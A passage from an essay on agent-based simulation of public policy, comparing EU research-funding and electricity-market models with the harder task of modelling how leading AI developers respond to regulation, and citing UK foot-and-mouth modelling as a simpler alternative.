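Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the model's forecasts with what happened under Horizon 2020. Evidence that officials used the model would not show that its forecasts were accurate.

The forecasts assumed that only one feature of the programme changed, but in practice the rules and the budget changed together. A fair comparison would require running the model again with the rules and budget that the Commission actually adopted, and checking whether it reproduced the later pattern of projects and participants. The modellers released the software, but the Commission did not allow them to release the data behind it. Gilbert and colleagues report that by 2018 only one of the policy models they describe was still being maintained, and it was a model of animal disease.

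### Electricity and carbon: the EMLab model

Modellers of energy policy can check more of their assumptions. *Simulating climate and energy policy with agent-based modelling*, by Chappin, de Vries and colleagues, presents the Energy Modelling Laboratory (EMLab), which simulates investment in European power generation. Researchers can add modules for carbon policy, support for renewables, payments for keeping spare capacity, and the varying output of wind and solar power. Chappin and colleagues have used EMLab to study reforms of the EU's emissions trading system, under which a power company must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits.

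Physical facts and market prices narrow down what a simulated power company will do. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a gas plant 0.4, and that coal power is €15 cheaper per megawatt-hour before carbon costs. Gas becomes cheaper when an allowance costs more than €30. A modeller can look up fuel prices, emissions and allowance prices, then check whether companies switched from coal to gas at about that price.

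Investment is harder to model, because a new plant may run for decades and the company has to guess future prices and policies. The modeller must choose a rule for how the company makes those guesses, much as in a model of AI developers. But the modeller can test this rule against a record of the plants that companies have built.

### What AI governance shares with these cases

All three fields involve a government that can describe a rule before adopting it, and organisations that respond to the rule and to each other. The evidence about those responses differs greatly:

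| | EU research funding | Electricity | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 1,183 projects under similar rules | Years of prices, output and emissions | Few rules, most of them recent |
| Main actors | Thousands of organisations | Many power companies | A few companies |
| What outsiders can observe | Who won funding and with whom | Which plants ran and which ones companies built | Products, test scores and some incidents, but little of the safety work |

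Dave and colleagues calibrated almost none of the main assumptions in their market simulation. More computing power would not supply the missing information about how particular companies respond to particular rules. There are also so few leading developers that an unusual decision by one could change the whole outcome, whereas a single university makes little difference to a network of thousands.

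Another difference is that no organisation in INFSO-SKIN exaggerates its skills or hides a failure. Organisations apply for research grants because they want the money, and the simulated Commission knows every applicant's true expertise. An AI regulator has to expect both exaggeration and concealment, so even a perfect record for the funding model would be little evidence of how well a similar model would handle companies that evade inspection.

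The method would transfer most easily to public grants for AI safety research. A government that ran several rounds of such grants would have the same kind of records as the Commission, and could improve on the Commission's records by also keeping unsuccessful applications.

For regulation, a simpler model may be more useful until better data exist. Gilbert and colleagues describe a British example from 2002, after an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. Farmers could not move livestock off a farm for 20 days after a new animal arrived, and the government needed to know within months whether it could relax this standstill rule. It had little data on animal movements, so the modellers left out individual farms and included only the factors essential to the decision. Experts and the industry checked the work at every stage. The modellers found that the time taken to detect the disease mattered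 much more than the length of the standstill, which the government cut to six days. Modellers built an agent-based version with individual farms later, when they had much richer data.

Another of their projects modelled how people respond to health advice during a flu epidemic. The modellers had expected to find data linking the advice to changes in individual behaviour, but there were none, a problem closer to that of AI governance. They therefore worked out what data researchers should collect next. An AI regulator introducing an audit scheme could collect similar data by recording how much testing each developer does before and after the scheme begins.
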